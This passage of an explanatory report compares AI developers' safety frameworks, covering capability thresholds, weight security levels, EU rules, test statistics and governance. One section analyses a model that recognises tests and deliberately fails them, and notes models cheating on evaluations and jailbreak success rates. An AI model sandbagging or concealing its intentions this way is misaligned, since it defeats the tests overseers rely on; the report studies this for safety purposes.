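| Google | Critical, manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm | Capability and outcome | Misuse could cause large-scale harm |
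| Google | Critical, AI research (two levels) | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities | Outcome; capability | Could weaken society's ability to manage AI risks |
| Google | Tracked, weapons | Creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | Uplift and outcome | Catches smaller risks |
| Google | Tracked, stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Capability | Misalignment risk may begin here |
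| Meta | High | Could "substantially contribute" to a listed threat once deployed | Outcome and uplift | Based on threat models for each outcome |
| Meta | Critical | Could do so during development, or uniquely enable a threat that safeguards can't adequately mitigate | Outcome and uplift | Ordinary development may be incompatible with the security needed |

Each company set its own thresholds, though several consulted outside experts. Anthropic argues that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

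Thresholds with similar labels can have different criteria. A model meets OpenAI's Critical biological threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new agent. It meets Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that can't replace such a specialist but helps one achieve something previously out of reach clearly meets OpenAI's definition and may not meet Anthropic's.

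Meta's Critical threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model. If two models would be equally dangerous when released, but Meta knows how to contain only one of them, that one may be rated High and the other Critical. These ratings reflect risk better than ratings based on capability alone, but a developer can lower a model's rating by becoming more confident in its safeguards.

The AI research thresholds are harder to derive because the harm isn't a particular attack. Anthropic worries that faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner, before anyone has prepared for them. In 2026 it defined doubled progress as two years' normal progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be nine times nine, or 81-fold. Doubling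 researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress, because progress also depends on other inputs.

Google gives no figure for how much AI progress must accelerate. Its threshold for full automation is met when a model can replace any team working on AI capabilities at comparable cost. Anthropic's is met when models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, even if the models cost up to five times as much.

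### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an easier trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, without having to agree with anyone on what "significant" means. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶.

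Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU figure. Training it on 20 trillion tokens exceeds that figure, regardless of whether the extra text is about virology or films.

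As algorithms improve, developers also need less compute to reach the same ability. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the EU threshold. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve models without another large training run. Better tools and prompting methods can also bring out further abilities in a model without more training compute.

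The Frontier Model Forum considers compute easier to measure than capability but a worse proxy for risk, so compute is more useful for choosing which models to test than for judging their risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses legal compute thresholds to determine which models it covers and has separate capability tiers for those models. Google considers a model's size, origins and general benchmark scores when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment. This makes an efficient model less likely to go untested just because it is small.

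### How many levels, and compared with what

An additional level is useful only if the developer would do something different there and can tell when a model has reached it. Google's Tracked Capability Levels meet the first condition. They cover a lower level of harm than its Critical Capability Levels, and Google assesses the remaining risk at them without the safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that it uses at a Critical Capability Level. Anthropic is considering something similar for AI research, where its current threshold is so demanding that earlier thresholds with milder requirements may make sense.

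The second condition is harder to meet. In the biological thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum compiled in 2025, Microsoft had three levels above "low". An assessor had to distinguish "some assistance" to an expert from "meaningful uplift", and a novel threat from a "highly dangerous" novel one. If the tests can't separate two such levels, having both leads to more arguments about the label without improving the choice of safeguards. OpenAI now has two levels, which clearly differ in the action they require. High requires adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical also requires them during development.

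Some thresholds describe a model's capabilities without comparing them with anything else. Under the Critical cyber threshold described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, a model must be able to discover new flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human directing it step by step. A competitor's release doesn't change whether a model can do this, but it may change the danger, because defenders can use similar models to find and fix the flaws first.

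An uplift threshold is set relative to the help people already have, so its meaning depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High biological threshold, and Google uses a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines avoid the drift described earlier, but they become harder to reproduce as the tools of 2021 fall out of ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run.

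Google judges whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing it with a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however, it may consider whether other companies have released similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. Competitors' releases can therefore reduce the protection a model needs without changing the threshold.

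### How much to publish

Meta withholds the full list of steps in its threat scenarios and the abilities each step requires. This is reasonable because a document that explains where attackers fail, and which skills would help them succeed, could itself be useful to an attacker. Meta also keeps some tests from the teams that train its models so that those teams can't tune a model to the tests. If the test questions were published, they could end up in the training data.

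Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test measures the bottleneck. A company could publish an alarming threat scenario and then test for an ability that its model happens to lack. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing the harm, the type of attacker, the baseline and the score that triggers action, while showing the dangerous details only to independent reviewers. Meta publishes its 75% cyber figure, which gives critics something specific to dispute.

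Anthropic leaves its threshold definitions open-ended because, it says, it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This avoids locking in a bad test, but it weakens the advance commitment because a company can choose the test after seeing the model.

### How early to act

A safety margin has to cover both the abilities that testers fail to bring out and the growth in a model's abilities between tests. Suppose a developer wants to act before a model can solve 80% of a set of laboratory problems. Scores are rising by five percentage points a month, the developer tests every four months, and its testers may underestimate the model's score by ten points. The developer should act at a measured score of 50%, because the true score could already be 60% and could reach 80% before the next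 test. Testing every month would let it wait until the measured score reached 65%.

Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels to get a warning before the next full assessment. It may lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. It may also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the test was too easy, but Google should publish its evidence, because outsiders would otherwise see only that a model reached the threshold and Google then raised it.

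The margin has been hard to quantify. Anthropic originally wanted a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale between its warning tests and the dangerous capability. In 2024 it acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions.

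OpenAI instead acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, the work would have continued for several more weeks without the stronger protection.

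The weakness of this approach is that it eventually becomes hard to show that capable models are below a threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that ruling out its previous AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. It decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if it judged that the model was below the threshold. The reports therefore don't depend on a judgment that the company could no longer make with much confidence.

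The wording of Anthropic's current threshold adds another margin, because it counts doubled progress that the company expects as well as progress it has observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

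There was a practical reason to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. A company that waits to observe a doubling will already have gone through part of the acceleration it was meant to prepare for. But an expectation is harder for an outsider to check than a test result, and a company could delay finding that it has met the threshold by forecasting less acceleration.

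## Setting the security level that each threshold requires

Most of a developer's safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. If someone copies the weights, the monitoring, filters and access limits stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests. Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

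A capability threshold therefore needs a matching level of protection against theft. In the worked example above, the unprotected model adds 0.04 attacks a year and the limit is 0.0001. Suppose the safeguards stop all the uplift for as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. The limit then allows only a 0.25% chance that both groups have a stolen copy in a given year. The developer can't take a stolen copy back, so the risk grows each year. If the chance of theft were 0.1% a year, the developer would exceed the limit in the third year.

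Nobody can estimate the chance of theft that precisely. Developers instead name the attackers their security should withstand, and both Google and Anthropic refer to RAND's scale when they do so.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each category of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) for each category, with a benchmark listing the minimum measures a system at that level would probably need. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

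| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
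| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

SL3 adds protection against the company's own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL4, a developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

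The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The SL4 attacker is therefore more clearly defined than the measures that would stop it.

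A developer can't determine its security level by averaging its strengths and weaknesses. Excellent network security doesn't make up for poor vetting of staff, and one badly protected copy of the weights can make every precaution around the others useless.

### Matching levels to thresholds

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had to adopt its ASL-3 Security Standard when a model reached certain thresholds. It revised the policy in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry at its two most demanding thresholds and says it can't commit to that level on its own.

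Google recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level. It has added an intermediate level, SL2+, which supplements SL2 with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google can accept a level lower than the recommended one if it judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches the protection of similar models elsewhere.

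OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, requires "appropriate security controls" while a High model is in development. A Critical model must have safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI lists its protections for weights, including encryption, approval by several people and limits on the rate of access, in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, but doesn't assign them to risk tiers or name a RAND level.

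| Developer | Threshold | What the company undertakes | Level it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 (known weapons) | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | CB-2 (novel weapons) | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Ambitious security research; logging and analysis of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |
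| Google | Critical, weapons, cyber and manipulation | The recommended level, or security it judges adequate | SL2+ |
| Google | Critical, accelerated AI research | The same | SL3 |
| Google | Critical, fully automated AI research | The same | SL4 |
| OpenAI | High | Appropriate security controls during development | None named |
| OpenAI | Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce risk during development | None named |

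Anthropic and Google both base the required security on who would gain most from the model. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams, so it wants security that such teams couldn't defeat. Google's weapons threshold concerns groups with low to medium resources, and Google argues that these groups are unlikely to be capable of the thefts SL3 is meant to prevent.

Google's argument works only if the thief and the user are the same. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, and a group with no hacking ability could then download them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Some of the extra measures in SL2+ reduce this problem because they target insiders and well-resourced criminals. But when choosing a security level, a developer should consider who could steal the weights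 and pass them on, as well as who would use them.

For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal the model. It still recommends only SL2+ because it doubts that higher security would justify the harm to innovation, given that defenders could use AI too and society could adapt after a theft. This is a judgment about how much risk to accept, but Google doesn't estimate how much harm attackers might do before defenses improved.

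Google recommends SL3 for models that accelerate AI research. A thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones, which favors strong security. However, Google expects the acceleration to come from several models working within a company's research systems, so the weights of one model would be less useful elsewhere. For models that can replace whole research teams, Google recommends SL4 despite the drawbacks, because it thinks a thief with enough computing power could advance very quickly.

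### The European Union's security commitment

The *Code of Practice* (2025) comes from the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Under Commitment 6, companies that sign the code promise to protect each model well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release acceptable until they securely delete the model's weights or make them public.

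Under the Code, each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover attackers outside government, insiders and any others the company expects, given its models' current and predicted capabilities. "Insiders" includes AI models that might copy themselves out of the company. The attackers that the goal must cover are roughly those that RAND covers at SL3, although the Code doesn't set a RAND level and each company decides whether to expect attacks by states.

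The Code also lists specific measures, which span several RAND levels. In RAND's benchmarks, multifactor authentication is at SL1, a separate guest network is at SL2, and integrity tests for staff are at SL4. A company may replace a listed measure if the alternative achieves the same objective, and it may phase in its protections as the model becomes more capable.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. RAND says that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value, and the exemption extends this reasoning to weaker models. If a public model gives each group in the worked example a 1.1% chance of success, stealing a private model that gives them 0.9% gains them nothing. Money spent guarding the private model would do more good elsewhere. The developer's other duties under the Code, including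 safeguards on use, still apply.

The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities count when judging whether a model is "inferior", or how a company should compare them. A private model could be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at virology, perhaps because the public model's developer removed dangerous biology from its training data. Someone planning a biological attack would then have good reason to steal the private model. Attackers might also get more from using both models together than from using either alone.

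The Code uses a better comparison to decide when a company can do less testing. The company's model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and score no higher than it on tests of both general ability and the particular risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also allow a safety margin for errors. Using this comparison for the security exemption would remove most of the problem with virology.

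A second objection is that one company's release can end another company's duty to guard its model against theft. If someone published a model slightly better than the private one that gives a 2.1% chance of success, the private model would become exempt even though the danger had just increased. The exemption is still defensible as a rule about theft, because most of the harm would come from the public release, and guarding the private model wouldn't reverse it. But being exempt doesn't show that a model is safe. The number of exempt models depends on how far public models trail the best private ones.

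### Checking a claimed level

Companies say little publicly about which RAND level they meet. Google says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends, and Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification, which covers a company's system for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether the company's controls worked over a period of time. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether a particular model's weights would be protected from an attack by a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

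In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. If she is right, few if any companies could meet the SL4 recommendations in the table.

RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google cites this warning to explain why it follows RAND's goals and principles rather than the listed measures. This is fair, because a company with unusual systems may reach the same goal in another way. But it also means that "SL3" on its own commits Google to very little that an auditor could check.

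A more useful claim would name the attackers, list and explain any departures from RAND's benchmark, and describe who tried to break in and what access they had. RAND's SL3 benchmark already calls for an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and tests what an insider could do. The SL4 benchmark adds repeated attempts to extract the weights and requires testers with experience of intelligence agencies. A successful break-in would disprove the claim, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because a state may have methods that the testers lack.

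The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most sophisticated intruders stay hidden for years. The Code requires a company to report the theft of its weights within five days of learning about it, so a theft the company never learns about goes unreported.

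When a company puts a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report explaining its Security Goal, its protections and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. The report must also justify any departure from the Code's listed measures. The Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary. This sensibly protects details that could help a thief. However, the report is due only when the model reaches the market, and thieves can steal the weights months earlier. The Code also requires regular outside security reviews only if the company lacks enough in-house expertise, so the Office may have to rely on the company's account.

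About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good enough. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports can also criticize the reasoning, including the discussion of security. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers a model past its automated AI research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. It must also arrange an external review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, requests one.

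RAND also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It found that a working system needs four things: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Of these, AI developers' frameworks mostly supply the security requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for AI data centers, would make the requirements at the highest security level more specific, but someone would still have to inspect the data centers to verify compliance.

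### When the model is ready before the security

Developers can train more powerful models faster than they can rebuild their data centers. RAND expected some of the work for SL5 to take years. In the earlier example, a developer wants protection in place before a model can solve 80% of a set of laboratory problems, and scores rise by five percentage points a month. If the security work takes a year, the developer has to start when the model scores 20%. If it takes two years, the developer has to start before the model can solve any of the problems, so it must rely on a forecast.

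A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so delaying the release doesn't protect them. A developer can add filters just before launch, but security has to be in place earlier. This is a good reason for OpenAI to require security controls during development for models that reach its High capability threshold, even though its other safeguards only need to be ready before deployment.

A developer that discovers the gap late could stop training, delete the weights, or store them on a network with no outside connection until the stronger protections are ready. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires this kind of isolation for weights that aren't in production use, and in 2024 RAND thought that standard products and practices couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Isolation would cost the developer revenue and slow its research but preserve its investment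 in training. It is less practical for a model that automates AI research, because that model is valuable to the developer only if it works inside the developer's systems.

OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026 was a narrower step. The Code would require a company to act before proceeding if inadequate security made the overall risk unacceptable. Google's alternative test is looser, because if a model needs SL4 and Google has only reached SL3, the company can proceed if it judges SL3 adequate.

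### When rivals protect similar models less well

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance a year of losing its weights to thieves. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 41%. If one company cuts its chance to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 35%, and it might not fall at all if thieves switch to an easier target. If all five make the same improvement, it falls to about 5%.

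Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. Anthropic uses a similar argument to explain why it separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations. It says that if careful developers paused to improve their protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened.

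The argument is weakest for the company with the best model. Until a rival catches up, a thief has nothing comparable to steal elsewhere, so cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 1% removes 90% of the danger. A leading developer therefore has more reason to adopt a high security level alone than a company with four equally capable rivals does.

Securing a leading developer's model weights may not preserve its lead for long, because a rival could steal its research ideas and use them to train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* examines the theft of such ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation. It proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them.

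If every developer used Google's option to match the security of similar models, each could point to the others and none would have to improve. A developer could instead promise to meet a higher level as long as its competitors do. Anthropic has made some commitments of this kind, and it suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply, and developers can't respond to each other's security levels without a way to verify them.

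## Testing a model and deciding whether to proceed

After choosing its thresholds and security levels, a developer has to judge each new model against them. It tests the most dangerous things the model can do and compares the results with the thresholds. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer assesses its safeguards, estimates the residual risk, sets out the argument for going ahead and asks someone senior for approval. After release, the developer looks for signs that its judgment was wrong.

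A mistake in the first test can lead a developer to skip all the later steps. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk, so Google doesn't have to estimate its residual risk or write a safety case.

### Testing at full strength

Testers want to know what a capable attacker could get out of the model, including one who has stolen the weights. So they turn off the filters, work around the refusals, and give the model good tools and plenty of computing power. Google also tries to test the kinds of systems people are likely to build around the model.

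Google acknowledges that others, including attackers, may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests have to be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research, so in that area it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. This provides information that benchmarks don't, but outsiders can't check it.

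Google carries out its full assessment before a new model's first external release. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the risk. This rule does not prevent employees from using the model earlier.

### Ruling a capability out

Suppose a developer decides that a model crosses a threshold if it can complete a certain dangerous task in at least 5% of attempts. The testers make 59 independent attempts, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 5%, each attempt would have a 0.95 probability of failing, and the probability that all 59 fail would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. For any higher success rate, that probability would be lower. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

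"95% confidence" means that this method would wrongly clear a model at or above the threshold less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the tested model has a 95% chance of being below the threshold, because that chance also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

As a rule of thumb, the number of attempts needed is three divided by the success rate the developer wants to rule out. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If an expert needs a day to grade each attempt, even the 1% test takes more than a year of one person's work. A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to try many times.

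If one of 59 attempts succeeds, the testers can't rule out a 5% success rate. They would then need 93 attempts in total, with no further successes, to rule it out. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, they would need at least seven successes in 59 attempts. With one to six successes, they can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

The developer also has to count every test it runs. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 5%, and reports only the result with the fewest successes. The chance that at least one version fails all 59 attempts is about 39%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting all the results prevents this.

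The attempts must also be independent. Six tries at each of ten tasks make 60 attempts, but if the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information and the test has only ten independent attempts. Ten failures rule out only a success rate above 26%.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the testers got less out of the model than an attacker would. If success is ten times as likely with an attacker's tools as with the testers' tools, a measured rate just below 5% means a true rate of almost 50%. Making more attempts with the testers' tools would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

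A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it can do the dangerous task 40% of the time, but it recognizes 90% of tests and fails those on purpose. Its measured success rate is then 4%, and it has about a 9% chance of failing all 59 attempts. If it recognizes every test, it will fail all 59.

Testers can look for such behavior in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks on "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. These checks make a failed attempt more informative, but a model that hides its intentions well would still pass the capability test and appear honest.

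Cheating can make a result hard to interpret even when the testers notice it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

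How much the scoring method matters depends on the threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets two of its sample thresholds at tasks that take human experts eight hours. If METR's tasks were a fair measure of the abilities those thresholds cover, Sol would be above eight hours under every scoring method. If the threshold were 40 hours, however, whether Sol had crossed it would depend on the scoring method. No method is obviously correct, because when a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task.

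### When nobody can tell

If the model succeeds in between one and six of 59 attempts, the developer can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold and needs a rule for deciding what to do. It could apply the safety level only after showing that the model has crossed the threshold, or apply it unless it can show that the model hasn't. OpenAI takes the second approach, as other developers have, and applies the stronger safeguards when it can't rule the capability out.

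The argument for this rule is that unnecessary safeguards cost the developer money and annoy its users, while missing safeguards could lead to many deaths. The developer also can't take back a stolen or published model. The rule gives developers a reason to build better tests, since a vague result no longer works in their favor. But a developer facing expensive safeguards also has a reason to keep testing until it gets the result it wants.

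Precautionary decisions can also become precedents. METR's template notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a biological threshold. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has reached it too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people, shows otherwise. This saves each developer from arguing the question again. However, no one had shown that the original three models were over the threshold, so dozens of later models could be presumed to be over it with the same uncertainty unless somebody runs such a study.

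### Safeguards and residual risk

If a model has reached a threshold, or might have, the next step is to test how well the safeguards work. METR's template calls for thousands of hours of attacks on a model with dangerous biological abilities, without anyone finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that reliably gets around the safeguards. As with capability tests, how reliable the result is depends on the skill of the people doing the testing.

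Testers can also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. According to Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has to detect and block such users before they succeed. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

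The developer then assesses the residual risk. For misuse, Google considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how often similar harms have happened before. It requires this assessment only for external release, so employees can use the model and researchers can keep developing it without one. For models that could automate AI research, Google also requires an assessment before high-risk internal use. It admits that its assessments are often partly subjective.

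Developers usually publish their risk estimates in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can see that the company became more worried, but "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, so they can't compare it with a risk limit such as the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example.

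### Writing the safety case

In a safety case, the developer must explain how its evidence supports its conclusion. In the worked example, a developer might claim that releasing a model adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack. To support this, it would have to show four things, each with its own evidence: that no more than two groups a year will attempt such an attack, that the unprotected model gives each group at most two percentage points of uplift, that the safeguards stop at least 99.75% of that uplift, and that nobody will steal the weights.

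Setting out the claims lets a reviewer see how uncertain the conclusion is and which claim is weakest. If all four claims have to be true, the developer is 95% sure of each, and errors in them are independent, the developer can be only about 81% sure that they all hold. The weakest claim here is probably the number of groups, which no test of the model can establish.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behavior. OpenAI called true safety cases an aspiration because new abilities and complications emerge as models improve, making it hard to match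 the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

This is a fair description of the problem, which also limits what an approved document can prove. OpenAI has to write about a model whose behavior may change during the training run the document covers, without the decades of data on how parts fail that an aircraft engineer can rely on. The document is still useful if it states which observations would make OpenAI stop the run.

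### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI introduced the framework in 2023, it also gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions.

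Anthropic's 2024 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gave both bodies time to object but did not require their approval. The 2025 version of Google's framework assigned internal bodies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, to review and approve response plans.

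At all three companies, the final decision belongs to people whose employer benefits from the release. METR's template is stricter for models that could automate AI research. A developer would need both a governance board and an outside organization to approve its safety case before using such a model internally.

Outsiders can examine some decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. For this review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was enough to check much of the reasoning, but METR could only publish its opinion.

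OpenAI began a broader program in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

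The missing access makes it harder to check a decision to proceed. Assessors who can use OpenAI's research tools may learn whether a test works, but they are less likely to learn that an employee disagreed with the result and was overruled.

### After release

After releasing a model, the developer can gather evidence that it couldn't get in the laboratory, such as attempted attacks and unexpected uses. Google uses what it learns from monitoring to update its tests and safeguards. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

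Safeguards can fail without any change in the model. The Next Web found a serious case in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026, which left 133 million conversations unfiltered. Testing the filters by attacking them before release would not have revealed this, because they might have worked perfectly wherever they ran.

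Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and probably a less dangerous one, so the number of conversations is a poor measure of the harm. But even a small gap in filter coverage matters when the limit is strict. In the worked example, the safeguards have to stop 99.75% of the uplift, so if more than 0.25% of dangerous requests bypass the filters, developers can't meet the limit by improving the filters. Developers should measure how many conversations their filters cover as well as how often the filters work.

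### GPT-6 Astra

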